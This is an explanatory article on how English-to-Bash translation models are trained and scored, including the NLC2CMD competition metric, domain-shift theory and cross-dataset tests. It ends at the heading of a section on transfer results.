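# Testing code generators on data from another source: out-of-distribution generalisation in natural-language-to-command models

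## What does a natural-language-to-command model do, and how is its output scored?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to handle data that differ from its training data. Code generators are models that turn a request in ordinary language into a program, and how well they generalise in this way is still an open question. Researchers mostly test them on examples set aside from the same collection as the training examples. A good result on such a test means that the model can handle similar requests, but it doesn't measure how the model would do on requests that other people wrote with other commands in mind.

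The translation of English into Bash commands is a case small enough to follow in detail. Bash is a shell, a program that reads typed commands and has the operating system carry them out, and it is the default one on Linux. People who know what they want done but have forgotten the command must dig through manual pages or forums to find it. A natural-language-to-command model takes the request and returns the command. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, illustrate the task with the request "List files in the /workspace directory that were accessed over an hour ago", for which a correct answer is:

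`find /workspace -type f -amin +60`

The first word, `find`, is the utility, the program being run. `-type` and `-amin` are flags, options that change what the utility does. The rest are arguments, the values it works on: the directory `/workspace`, the letter `f` for ordinary files, and `+60` for more than sixty minutes. Longer commands chain utilities with a pipe (`|`), which feeds the output of one into the next. For instance, `find /workspace -type f | wc -l` lists the files and then counts them.

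Utilities and flags come from fixed lists, but an argument can be any file name or number, so arguments are hard to learn from a modest number of examples. A common solution is to use command templates, which replace arguments with placeholders. *NL2CMD* (Fu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of `split -n 1000 /usr/bin/gcc`, which becomes `split -n NUMBER FILE`. Using placeholders cut the Bash vocabulary that the paper's models had to learn from 8,184 items to 776. After translation, another step replaces the placeholders with values from the English request, where the request contains them. A request to delete files "with a specific inode number" doesn't include the number, so that placeholder is left unfilled.

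### Learning from pairs

A natural-language-to-command model is trained on thousands of pairs, each containing an English description and a reference command that carries out the described task. For each pair, the model uses the description to assign a probability to each successive piece of the command, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the reference command a little more probable. Given a new request, the model builds the commands to which it assigns the highest probability, and it can return several of them in ranked order.

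Fine-tuning uses the same procedure, but the model has already learned from a large body of general text before it trains on the pairs. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) describes NLC2CMD, a public contest at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which teams used both approaches. The winning team, Magnum, trained its own Transformers (the network design behind most current language models). The runner-up, Hubris, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

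Most of the pairs in this field trace back to one collection, *NL2Bash*, for which Lin, Wang and colleagues (2018) hired ten freelancers who knew shell scripting. The freelancers copied commands from question-and-answer forums, tutorials, technical blogs and course materials. For each command, they either copied the accompanying text or wrote their own one-sentence description, producing about fifty pairs an hour. They therefore started with the command and added the English afterwards, the reverse of what someone with a problem does at a terminal.

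The freelancers gathered 12,609 pairs. Automatic filters then removed commands that broke the syntax in the manual pages, used constructs such as loops and variable assignment, or wrapped code in another language such as Python. That left 9,305 pairs covering 102 utilities and 206 flags. The English descriptions are mostly accurate. Two other freelancers checked 100 training pairs for Lin and colleagues and found errors in 15, though in 13 of those the original annotator had misread only one piece of the command.

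The corpus also consists largely of commands that use one utility, `find`. Fu and colleagues found that 63.44% of commands begin with it in the competition's version of the data, which has 10,347 pairs and is somewhat larger than the published release. This has little to do with how people use Linux. Lin and colleagues first collected 5,413 commands containing `find` in a trial stage, and only then opened the collection to their full list of 135 utilities. `find` appears 6,268 times, the next most common utility, `xargs`, appears 1,047 times, and the 52 rarest utilities together appear 984 times.

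Agarwal and colleagues show the first guesses of the three best competition entries for a request to copy a file named `install.txt` to the home folder. The reference command is a plain `cp`, the standard copying utility, but all three guesses begin with `find`. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the dominance of `find` in the data.

To test a model, researchers withhold some of the pairs from training. Lin and colleagues grouped pairs with the same English description (ignoring differences such as capital letters and word endings) and randomly divided the groups in the ratio 10:1:1 into a training set, a development set for tuning, and a test set. They then moved any development or test pair whose command also occurred in the training set back into training. This left 8,090 training pairs, 609 development pairs and 606 test pairs. No description or command in the training set appears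 in the other two sets, so a model cannot score well by reproducing memorised pairs.

The model can still benefit from everything else the training and test sets share, which is usually called the distribution. This is roughly which kinds of request and command occur, how often they occur, and which commands go with which requests. A random split gives both sets the same distribution. If close to two-thirds of the training commands start with `find`, about the same share of the test commands will too.

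Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish a test set from a hold-out dataset, although many authors use the terms interchangeably. A test set comes from the same source as the training data and probably has the same distribution. A hold-out dataset comes from a different source, so they regard it as the harder test, and it is the one that bears on generality. "Source" covers the whole process that produced a dataset: where the requests and commands came from, who or what wrote them, and how they were filtered. For a model trained on 8,090 pairs from NL2Bash, the other 606 pairs are a test set, while a collection that Fu and colleagues later generated by machine would be a hold-out dataset.

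### Deciding whether a command is right

It is hard to decide whether a Bash command produced by the model is correct, because very different commands can do the same thing. Agarwal and colleagues point out that `tree /dirpath/`, `ls -R /dirpath/` and `find /dirpath -print` all list everything under a folder, using three different utilities. Because Bash can express any computation, no algorithm can decide for every pair of commands whether they do the same thing. Every scoring method is therefore an approximation, and different methods produce different errors.

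The simplest scoring method is exact match, which counts a prediction as correct only if it is identical to a reference command. It almost never accepts a bad command, but it rejects every good one that is missing from the references, and NL2Bash has an average of only 1.09 commands per description. Lin and colleagues therefore paid three freelancers to judge their systems' outputs and took the majority verdict. By that measure, the system with the best full-command result got the whole command right on its first attempt for 36% of the test requests, and the template right for 49%. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so when they had seven systems to compare, they had only 100 examples judged.

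They also tried BLEU, a machine-translation measure that counts short runs of words shared by the output and the reference. BLEU scores put the same system first as the human judges did, but the rankings differed further down, unsurprisingly, since one changed letter can reverse what a command does.

Template match is more lenient. It compares utilities and flags but ignores arguments, on the theory that a user who has the right command structure can fill in the file names. It is still much stricter than checking the utility alone. NeuLab, a language-technology research group, distributes a scorer for this task, and in its worked example the same predictions get a utility accuracy of 1.0 and a template match of 0.5. The weakness of template match is that some arguments change what the command does. If the model answers the request about `/workspace` with `-amin -60` instead of `-amin +60`,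 the template matches perfectly, but the command returns the files opened within the last hour, which are the ones the user did not want.

The alternative is to run the predicted and reference commands and compare the results. Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Execution-Based Evaluation of Natural Language to Bash and PowerShell for Incident Remediation*, favour execution because it judges what the code does and does not tie the model to one solution. Execution takes a lot of preparation. Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2023), in *InterCode*, started with 1,000 of the more complicated NL2Bash commands and kept 200. They dropped commands that would not run in their set-up, rewrote vague requests to mention particular files, and built file systems for the commands to act on. Each command runs in a container, an isolated miniature Linux system that can be deleted afterwards. The scorer then checks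 whether the prediction changed the same files as the reference, left them with the same contents, and printed the same output.

Scoring commands by executing them can be too strict or too lax. Westenfelder and colleagues give an example of excessive strictness in which the user asks for the disk usage of the current directory. `du -s .` prints a bare number, and `du -d 0 -h` prints a size in readable units. Either would satisfy the user, but the two outputs do not match as text. Agarwal and colleagues give an example of excessive laxity. In a directory that holds only `.txt` files, a command that deletes everything and a command that deletes only text files both leave the directory empty, but in a directory with other files, the first would delete those too. Running the commands in several directories with different contents makes such coincidences rarer but takes more preparation.

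### The competition score

The organisers of NLC2CMD considered scoring predictions by running them, but decided against it. They were still adding to the test set during the contest, so they could not prepare an environment for every command in advance. They had also chosen not to score arguments, which meant that many predictions could not run. They instead devised a score based on the command's text that still gives partial credit. Fu and colleagues use the same score, so interpreting their results requires understanding it.

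It starts with the flags. Take one utility in the prediction and the utility in the same position in the reference. Let P be the set of predicted flags, R the set of reference flags, and N the size of the larger set. The flag score is

S<sub>F</sub> = (2 × |P ∩ R| − |P ∪ R|) / N

or in words, twice the number of flags the two have in common, minus the number of different flags that appear in either, divided by N. (Fu and colleagues swap the two in their prose description, which has twice the union minus the intersection. Their equation is right.) If neither command has any flags the formula divides zero by zero, but the competition's own examples treat that case as full agreement.

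The flag score then goes into a score for the whole command. Let T be the number of utilities in the longer of the two commands and δ the model's stated confidence in its prediction, between 0 and 1. Each position from 1 to T contributes

½ × (1 + S<sub>F</sub>) if the utilities match, and −1 if they do not.

The command's score is the sum of these contributions, divided by T and multiplied by δ. If the dataset lists several reference commands, the generated command gets its highest score against any of them.

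Suppose the reference is `ls -l -a`, which lists the files in a directory with their details and includes the hidden ones. A model with full confidence would score as follows:

| Prediction | Flags in common | Flags in either | N | Flag score | Command score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `ls -a -l` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| `ls -l -a -h` | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| `ls -l` | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
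| `ls` | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| `ls -t -h` | 0 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −0.5 |
| `du -a` | – | – | – | – | −1 |

The order of flags doesn't affect the score. In these examples, a missing flag lowers the score by half a point and an extra one by a third of a point. Fu and colleagues give the range of the flag score as −1 to 1, but by the formula it can fall to −2 when the prediction and the reference have equal numbers of flags and none in common. Even a prediction with the right utility then gets a negative score, as in the fifth row. The score for a whole command stays between −1 and 1.

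Agarwal and colleagues' own example of superfluous flags gives a similar result. The reference is `find / -name linux` and the prediction is `find / -EXdsx -name linux`. The bundle `-EXdsx` counts as five flags, so the prediction has six flags, and one of them is right. The flag score is (2 − 6)/6, or about −0.67, and the command score is about 0.17.

Scoring is harsher for commands with pipes. If the reference is `find . -type f | wc -l` and the model returns only `find . -type f`, the first position contributes 1, the missing second position presumably counts as a mismatch and contributes −1, and the score is 0. Order also matters, so the two correct utilities in reverse order score −1 because neither is in the right position.

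Like template matching, the score ignores argument values, so `-amin -60` in place of `-amin +60` still gets a full 1. It also penalises correct commands that do the task differently from the reference. If the only reference for listing a folder uses `find`, then `ls -R /dirpath/` gets −1, the same as nonsense. The organisers reduced this problem for some of the test data by having three programmers write commands for nearly 1,000 requests from the log of Tellina, an earlier translation system with a public website. Most of those requests ended up with more than one reference.

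Westenfelder and colleagues measured how often this happens. They wrote two different correct commands for each of 300 requests, then made 300 non-equivalent pairs by matching commands with alternatives written for other requests, and tested how well each scoring method distinguished the two groups. With a pass mark of 0.75, the competition score identified only 20% of the equivalent pairs. Running the commands and comparing their outputs as text identified 65%, and running them and using a language model to judge the outputs identified 91%. Of the pairs that the competition score marked as equivalent, 98% were equivalent.

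The 20% figure is probably too pessimistic for a model that has learned the style of the reference commands, because the second command in each pair was included as an alternative. The output of a model trained on another dataset may be more like those alternatives. The 98% figure comes from a test with easy negatives, in which a command for one task was paired with a command for an unrelated task. Such pairs seldom look right, so the result is weak evidence about near misses such as the one with `-amin`.

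A competition entry could return up to five commands for each request. If at least one command has a positive score, the request's score is the highest of them. Otherwise, it is the average of them all. For example, scores of −1, −1, 0.5, −1 and −1 give 0.5, and five commands that all use the wrong utilities give −1.

This rule replaced an earlier one under which the organisers took the best score in every case. A command submitted with a confidence of 0 always scores 0, so a team could avoid a negative score on any request by using its last slot for such a command. Under the revised rule, four wrong answers submitted with full confidence and one command with zero confidence average −0.8.

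Teams could still raise their scores by adjusting their stated confidence. One team looked up the most similar requests in the training data and returned their commands. It trained a small statistical model to predict when its answers were likely to fail, and lowered its stated confidence on those requests. This raised its score from 0.429 to 0.472 by reducing the penalties on requests it expected to get wrong, without improving the commands.

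A system's final score is its mean score over all the test requests. Magnum won with 0.532, and Tellina, which the organisers ran as a baseline without retraining it, got 0.138. Fu and colleagues write these as accuracies of 53.2% and 13.8%, but they are averages on a scale whose lowest point is −1, not the share of commands that were right. A model that picks the wrong utility often enough scores below zero, and two of the "accuracies" Fu and colleagues report for their own results are negative.

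The share of correct commands also cannot be calculated from the average score. Suppose a model gets the utilities and flags exactly right for 45 requests out of 100 and, for each of the other 55, returns five confident guesses that all have the wrong utility. Its average score is −0.10, or "−10%". A second model scores 0.5 on 60 requests, with the right utility and half the flags each time, and −1 on the other 40. Its average is also −0.10, but it has produced no correct templates.

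## Why does a test set from the same source as the training data overstate how general a model is?

A score on a random split estimates the model's expected error on the distribution that produced the training data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) write L<sub>D</sub> for the chance that the model gets a fresh example from the distribution D wrong, and L<sub>S</sub> for the share of a test set S that it gets wrong. Nobody can measure L<sub>D</sub> directly, so researchers measure L<sub>S</sub> and assume that the two are close.

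If the test examples are independent random draws from D, they usually are close. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, caps the probability that they differ by ε or more at 2e<sup>−2nε²</sup>, where n is the number of test examples. For the 606 test pairs of NL2Bash, the measured share of wrong commands should be within about 5.5 percentage points of the expected share at least 95% of the time. A test set a hundred times larger would cut the margin to about half a point. (The NL2Bash split is not quite a random draw, because Lin and colleagues moved test pairs whose commands also occurred in training. That probably made the test a little harder.)

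Both L<sub>S</sub> and L<sub>D</sub> concern the same distribution, though. A model could return the right command whenever a task needs only NL2Bash's 102 utilities, and nonsense for every other request. It would get a perfect score on a test set from NL2Bash, whether that set held 606 pairs or 60 million, but would fail every request that needs other utilities. A model that handles every request correctly would get the same score on NL2Bash. A same-source result is therefore compatible with any error rate from 0% to 100% on data from other sources.

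Error is usually higher on data from other sources, although this argument does not require it to be. Training adjusts the model to whatever lowers its error on D, including habits that only work there. For example, if nearly two-thirds of the commands in the training data begin with `find`, guessing `find` when unsure raises the model's score on a same-source test but lowers it almost anywhere else.

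### How two sources can differ

Two collections of English and Bash pairs can differ in their requests. The competition's test data include both the full sentence "Find all empty files starting from the current directory and delete them" and the phrase "kill application". A model that has learned only from full sentences may fail on a two-word request even if it has seen the right utility many times. This is usually called covariate shift, provided the right command for any given request stays the same.

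Collections can also differ in their commands. A program that answers every request with `find` would get the first utility right 63% of the time on the competition's version of NL2Bash, but only 10% of the time on a collection where one command in ten starts with `find`. New utilities cause a more serious problem, because a model trained from scratch, with an output vocabulary taken from its training commands, cannot produce a utility that is missing from them.

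Finally, two collections can pair the same request with different commands. Agarwal and colleagues note that "list my files here" could reasonably become `ls`, `ls -l` or `ls -la`, among others. Suppose one dataset's annotators preferred plain `ls` and another's preferred `ls -l -a`. A model that learned the first convention would get a competition score of 0 for this request on the second dataset, although many users would be happy with its answer. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, uses the term "posterior drift" for a change in the relation between input and output. Rewording the training requests would not help, since the wording is the same in both datasets.

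In practice, these differences occur together. If one collection's users ask more about running processes and less about files than another's, both the requests and the commands differ, even if everyone agrees on which command suits which request.

### A bound on the error elsewhere

Some statement about the error on a new source is possible if one knows how the two sources are related. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a model h that answers yes-or-no questions and that belongs to some class of models, such as all linear classifiers. S now stands for the distribution behind the training data and T for the one on which the model will be used. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

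ε<sub>T</sub>(h) ≤ ε<sub>S</sub>(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the error on the new source. A same-source test set estimates ε<sub>S</sub>(h), the error on the old source.

Two models in the class may give different answers at one rate on the old source, S, and at another rate on the new source, T. The divergence term, ½ d(S, T), is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of models. If it is small, any two models that nearly agree on S can't differ much on T.

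The last term, λ, is the total error of the best joint predictor, the single model in the class whose errors on the two sources have the smallest sum. If λ is large, no model in the class does well on both sources, and training on one is unlikely to produce a good model for the other.

The proof compares h with the best joint predictor, h\*. On the new source, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h\* or where h\* is wrong. The rate of disagreement on the new source is at most the rate on the old source plus the divergence term. On the old source, h and h\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on the new source is therefore at most the sum of its error on the old source, the divergence term, and the errors of h\* on both sources.

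The theorem covers yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't apply directly to a model that writes whole commands. It does apply to the narrower task of predicting whether the right command for a request begins with `find`. In an invented example, if a classifier gets 5% of these questions wrong on NL2Bash, the divergence term between NL2Bash and a log of user requests is 0.30, and λ is 0.10, then the classifier's error on the log is at most 45%. It could be as low as 5%, but no lower, because the errors of any model in the class on the two sources add up to at least λ.

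That range is one reason the bound is more useful as a warning than as a prediction. Another is the size of the divergence term. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to predict which source an input came from. If the classifier has error rate e, the estimate is 1 − 2e, and the true term is at least that large. Requests written by freelancers and requests typed by users probably look quite different. If a classifier could sort them with 90% accuracy, the divergence term would be at least 0.8, and the bound would allow an error of 80% or more. The figure would be the same even if the two groups asked for the same tasks in different styles and a good model handled both.

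Ben-David and colleagues encountered this when they trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews and applied them to reviews of clothing. When the training reviews were of books or DVDs, their estimated distance from the clothing reviews was by itself well above one half, so the bound allowed error rates worse than random guessing. The researchers write that their plotted bounds are not meant as numerical estimates of the true error. Still, error on clothing was higher when the training reviews were more distant.

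λ is harder still to pin down, because measuring it takes labelled examples from the new source. Ben-David and colleagues remark that someone with enough of these would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere in the first place. For product reviews they could assume that λ is small, since "excellent" is praise for a book and for a saucepan. The assumption is riskier for Bash. If two datasets follow different conventions for the same request, every model must fail one of them, and λ stays large however similar the requests look.

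Tian's version of the bound has separate terms for covariate shift, posterior drift and the error from learning from a limited sample. Adding training examples from the old source shrinks only the last term, bringing the model closer to the best it can do on that source.

### Tests across datasets in image recognition

Image recognition researchers measured this effect long before anyone measured it for Bash. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) began with much the same test that Ben-David and colleagues had used to estimate divergence. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance. The classifier could have been relying on differences in subject, since some datasets contained mostly street scenes and others contained single objects.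 But when they repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, the classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% for chance. One dataset had mostly side views, and another had many racing cars.

They then chose six datasets that all contained labelled cars and people, trained a recogniser on each, and tested it on all six. The training sets were equal in size, with 500 images that contained the object and 2,000 that did not. The results for finding images with cars, in average precision (a measure of how reliably the recogniser ranks images with cars above the rest, with 100 as the best score), were:

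| Training dataset | Tested on the same dataset | Mean over the other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 30% |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28% |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 7% |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 73% |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 61% |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 48% |

The recogniser trained on Caltech-101 had by far the best same-source score, but it did worse on the other datasets than the one trained on PASCAL, whose same-source score was 35.2. Someone who compared only the same-source scores would have picked the wrong training set for general use.

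Drops of this kind depend on both how well the training data match the test data and how difficult the test data are. When Torralba and Efros repeated the exercise with people instead of cars, the recogniser trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet but averaged 33.9 on the other five datasets. The average was higher because two of those datasets, Caltech-101 and MSRC, were easy, and the recogniser scored 76.7 and 61.0 on them. To judge how well a model transfers to a dataset, one should also compare it with a model trained on that dataset. The recogniser trained on Caltech-101 scored 99.6 on that dataset, so the ImageNet recogniser's 76.7 is a loss by that comparison.

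The six datasets had different makers with different aims, which might explain the drops. Recht and colleagues tried to avoid such differences. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used image collections, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and period, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. They tested a wide range of published models on the new sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

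Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts. Random sampling error is the smallest, at about one percentage point for 10,000 new ImageNet images. The adaptivity gap comes from reusing the old test set, because researchers who spent years keeping whatever scored well on it may have tuned their models to those images. The rest is the distribution gap, the effect of a real difference between the old and new images.

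Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the distribution gap rather than to reuse of the old test sets. If reuse were the cause, the newest models should have gained least on the new images, because they came from the longest run of tuning. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues grant that reuse could still have added the same fixed amount to every model's drop.

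A further experiment located a large part of that gap in one step of the procedure. At least ten workers had looked at each candidate photograph and decided whether it showed the object in question. Recht and colleagues made three test sets from the same pool of photographs, which differed only in how many workers had to have picked an image:

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who picked them | Change in accuracy from the original test set |
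|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most-picked images in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

They checked the images by hand and removed the mislabelled ones from all three sets, but a filtering choice still changed average accuracy by 14 points. Building a Bash dataset involves many such choices. For example, Lin and colleagues excluded loops and variable assignments, and the competition organisers dropped every command that their parser could not take apart and reassemble exactly.

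The stable ranking doesn't always hold for language, so a same-source test can mislead even someone who uses it only to choose between models. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) compared random splits with newly collected text of a similar kind on seven language tasks, and the random splits overstated performance on all seven. In one task, a model had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. It made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on a random split, but only 45% fewer on new books. In part-of-speech labelling, removing one component from the model lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on news text from a different agency.

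That second task also shows that measured divergence can be a poor guide to error. A simple classifier based on common words could tell the old development text from the old test text with 64% accuracy, and from the new agency's text with 69%. By this measure, the new text differed from the development text only slightly more than the old test text did. Yet the labeller's score fell from 0.961 on the standard test set to 0.927 on the new text.

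An easier remedy would be to keep the single collection but split it so that the test data is unlike the training data, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. Søgaard and colleagues tried this, along with splits designed to make the two parts as different as possible. Splitting by length still overestimated performance on five of the seven tasks, and the splits designed for maximum difference did so on four. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) reports a similar experiment on dividing words into their meaningful parts. When the new test words were deliberately unlike the rest, scores from random splits were too high by an average of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores from deliberately unlike splits by 0.09. The models trained on random splits still did better on the new words. Making the two parts unlike each other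 can give a more accurate estimate, but it also leaves the model with less variety to learn from.

### The NLC2CMD test set

The 2020 competition came close to testing Bash models on new sources. Its organisers added requests they had collected from outside NL2Bash to the test set, but they also kept the requests from NL2Bash.

In the first phase, the test set was a random sample of 1,000 pairs from a filtered version of NL2Bash. For the second phase, the organisers added 324 pairs from the log of Tellina, the earlier translation system. For the final phase, they added another 543 from the same log and from a public data drive in which 21 people submitted pairs through the competition's website. The final set held 1,867 pairs, 54% from NL2Bash and 46% new. The new pairs included 27 utilities absent from the NL2Bash training data, which raised the number of utilities from 101 to 128.

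The organisers warn that scores may be inflated. They had drawn their 1,000 pairs with a different random seed from the one behind the public release of NL2Bash, so the two splits did not line up. The public training set contains about 87% of the corpus. A team that trained on it could have trained on most of the 1,000 test pairs without meaning to. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the samples may overlap but do not give a count. (For the runner-up, which started from a pre-trained model, there is the added possibility of contamination from web text.)

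The final test set kept the 1,324 pairs from the first two phases, which made up 71% of it. Teams could make up to 100 submissions in those phases and see their scores, so they could have tuned their systems to these pairs. Recht and colleagues looked for the effect of such tuning, called the adaptivity gap, in image recognition and did not find it. That result may not hold here, because a set of about a thousand pairs is easier to tune to than one with tens of thousands of images.

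The organisers chose this design because NL2Bash was the only dataset available when the contest began, and because they wanted to keep the distribution from changing much between phases. That makes sense for a fair contest, but it meant that the final score could not measure performance on new sources separately.

The final scores were:

| Team | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Magnum | Five Transformers combined | 0.532 |
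| Hubris | Two fine-tuned GPT-2 models | 0.513 |
| jb | One model picks the utility, a Transformer writes the command | 0.499 |
| AICore | Two small Transformers in sequence | 0.489 |
| AINixCLAISimple | Looks up similar training requests | 0.429 |
| coinse-team | Predicts utilities and flags separately | 0.163 |
| Tellina | Earlier recurrent network, not retrained | 0.138 |

The fifth entry, from the team that adjusted its stated confidence, is the most informative for this question. It only finds similar requests in the training data and returns their commands. It judges similarity by shared words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the data. The simplest version returned the top five commands and scored 0.361, about 2.6 times Tellina's score. Adding pairs from AInix, a separate project on language interfaces to the shell, raised the score to 0.404. Removing repeated commands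 from the five answers raised it to 0.413, and recognising file names and numbers as such raised it to 0.429. The team's best version reached 0.472, but the upload failed, so the leaderboard shows a version close to the previous one.

Looking up old answers thus scored within 0.06 of the winner. That gap slightly overstates how good the lookup's commands were, because its last gain, from 0.429 to 0.472, came from adjusting its confidence. Even so, 0.429 is a high score for a system that cannot put together a command it has not seen.

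A natural explanation is that many test requests had a near-duplicate in the training data. Lin and colleagues removed identical descriptions, but this leaves pairs that differ only in a file name or a turn of phrase, and a system can answer these without understanding how flags combine. If so, a system could score well on the test by recognising familiar requests, which helps much less on data from another source.

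The scores don't prove this, however. Lookup would score 0.361 if it returned a perfect command for 36% of requests and got zero on the rest, which would point to near-duplicates. It would also score 0.361 if it found the right utility and half the flags for 91% of requests and got −1 on the other 9%. That would point to the dominance of `find` and to a scoring rule that gives partial credit and counts the best of five answers. A similar score also doesn't mean that the Transformers worked in a similar way, because they may have got their points on different requests. Grouping the test requests by their similarity to the nearest training request, and scoring each system on each group, would have largely settled these questions.

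It is also unclear whether any team prepared for the 27 new utilities. The organisers provided the Linux manual pages so that systems could learn commands missing from the training pairs, and they write that no finalist used them. But Fu and colleagues, several of whom were on the winning team, write that jb, which finished third, built 200,000 extra training examples from the manual pages and another 78,000 by back-translation (using a model to translate commands into English). Even if their account is right, it is impossible to tell from the published scores whether these examples helped on the new utilities.

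We could answer much of this with a separate score for the new requests, but Agarwal and colleagues do not report one. Their first appendix gives worked examples of the scoring formula. The second lists ten test requests with the top three teams' first guesses, but not the source of each request.

What the pooled score allows is a matter of arithmetic. If a is a system's average score on the 1,000 NL2Bash pairs and b its average on the 867 new ones, its overall score is

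(1,000a + 867b) / 1,867

For Magnum this equals 0.532. If Magnum hypothetically scored 0.70 on the NL2Bash part, then b, its score on the new part, would be (993 − 700)/867, or about 0.34. An NL2Bash score of 0.80 would give about 0.22 on the new part, and a perfect 1.00 would give about −0.01. The published number is equally consistent with a score of 0.532 on both parts, or with a higher score on the new part than on the old.

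That last possibility is more plausible than it may seem, because most requests from the Tellina log had several reference commands to match, while those in NL2Bash had barely more than one on average. A model could therefore lose points on the Tellina requests because they were unfamiliar, but regain some because there were more correct answers to match. Even a breakdown of scores by source would have needed an adjustment for the number of references.

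## What happened when models trained on one Bash dataset were tested on another?

Fu and colleagues automatically generated a second collection of English and Bash pairs, trained the same kind of model on each collection, and tested each model on both, a comparison that the competition's pooled score does not allow. Each model got a positive score on the collection it was trained on and a negative score on the other.

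The researchers mainly wanted more training data, and testing models across datasets was secondary. To avoid paying freelancers, who produced fifty pairs an hour, they used a program to assemble the commands and a model to write the English.

### How the second dataset was made

For 38 of the most common utilities in NL2Bash, Fu and colleagues scraped the Linux manual pages for the order in which flags and arguments appear, the list of flags, and the kind of argument, if any, that each flag takes. The program combined these into 570,436 commands without a pipe, each with up to three flags and with placeholders for the arguments.

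For commands with pipes, they first looked at what NL2Bash contains. In the competition's version, 31.36% of commands have at least one pipe, and 70.33% of those have exactly one. In 43.71% of the single-pipe commands, `find` passes its results to `xargs` (which runs another command on them), `grep` (which searches text) or `sort`. This was the only piped pattern the generator covered. It joined 500 different `find` commands to 1,000 commands that use the other three utilities, which gave another 500,000 commands. The pattern makes up about a tenth of NL2Bash (the product of the three percentages) but nearly half of the generated dataset.

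Most of these million or so commands did not work. A script tested each one by replacing its placeholders with real values, such as `temp.txt` for `[File]`, and running it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a bad command can damage without harming the real one. The script kept commands that finished within half a second with an exit status of zero, which signals success. Only 13.3% passed (10.7% of commands without a pipe and 16.4% of those with one). The rate was around 50% for `grep` and `ls` and 30.4% for `find`. No command using `rev` or `rename` passed, so neither utility remained.

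An exit status of zero is a rough test of quality. Fu and colleagues point out that `cd .` passes, although it only changes to the current directory. Bash by default takes the exit status of a pipe from its last command, so a piped command can also pass even if its `find` half is broken. The test also rejects some good commands. `grep` exits with a status of 1 when it finds no matching line, so a correct search for a word that isn't in `temp.txt` fails.

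Fu and colleagues ran the same test on the NL2Bash commands, and 22.8% passed. Many of the others probably failed only because they refer to files or folders that the virtual machine didn't have. The generator's pass rate was lower than this before filtering, and every command in the finished generated dataset is valid only because the script removed those that failed. Fu and colleagues suggest that generation could eventually produce a higher share of valid commands than the freelancers did.

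Another weakness of machine-made commands is that some of their flags do nothing, as Ragsdale and Boppana (2025) point out in *ShIOEnv*. In `uname -a -s -r`, which prints information about the system, `-a` already covers whatever `-s` and `-r` would add. They trained small models on commands adapted from the generated dataset, but for a different task, predicting what a command does when it runs. Models trained on commands from their own, more tightly constrained generator scored 22.5 percentage points higher on a measure of how closely the predicted output matches the real one. This is only weak evidence that the older commands are poor training material, because the newer ones also covered 86 utilities. It also has no bearing on the English half of the pairs, which the task doesn't use.

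Fu and colleagues then discarded about half of the commands that had passed, to bring the mix of utilities closer to that of NL2Bash. In the final dataset, 69.9% of commands begin with `find`, compared with 63.44% in NL2Bash. The match is worse for less common utilities, as the competition's version of NL2Bash has 117 utilities and the generated dataset has about a third as many. NL2Bash also repeats popular commands (`cd [Directory]` occurs 13 times), while the generated dataset contains each command only once. The generator gave rare flags the same weight as common ones, so the dataset has many flag combinations that never occur in NL2Bash.

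The final dataset had 71,705 commands, 38,557 without a pipe and 33,148 with one. Another table in the paper lists 55,931 piped commands, which would be 78% of the dataset instead of 46%. The lower figure must be right, because it and the number of commands without a pipe add up to the stated total. Every piped command also begins with `find`, so the higher figure would push the share of `find` well above 69.9%. The paper gives the number of utilities as 35 in some places and 36 in others, a difference too small to affect the results.

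The commands still needed English descriptions, which Fu and colleagues produced by back-translation. They trained their translation model in reverse on NL2Bash, from Bash to English, and then ran it on all 71,705 commands. The commands had to run without an error, but they describe no comparable check on the English.

The two datasets are therefore not fully independent. NL2Bash determined which utilities the generator used, which ones it joined with pipes and roughly how often each appeared, and the back-translation model learned from it how to phrase requests. These links might make transfer between the two datasets easier than between unrelated ones.

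### The transfer table

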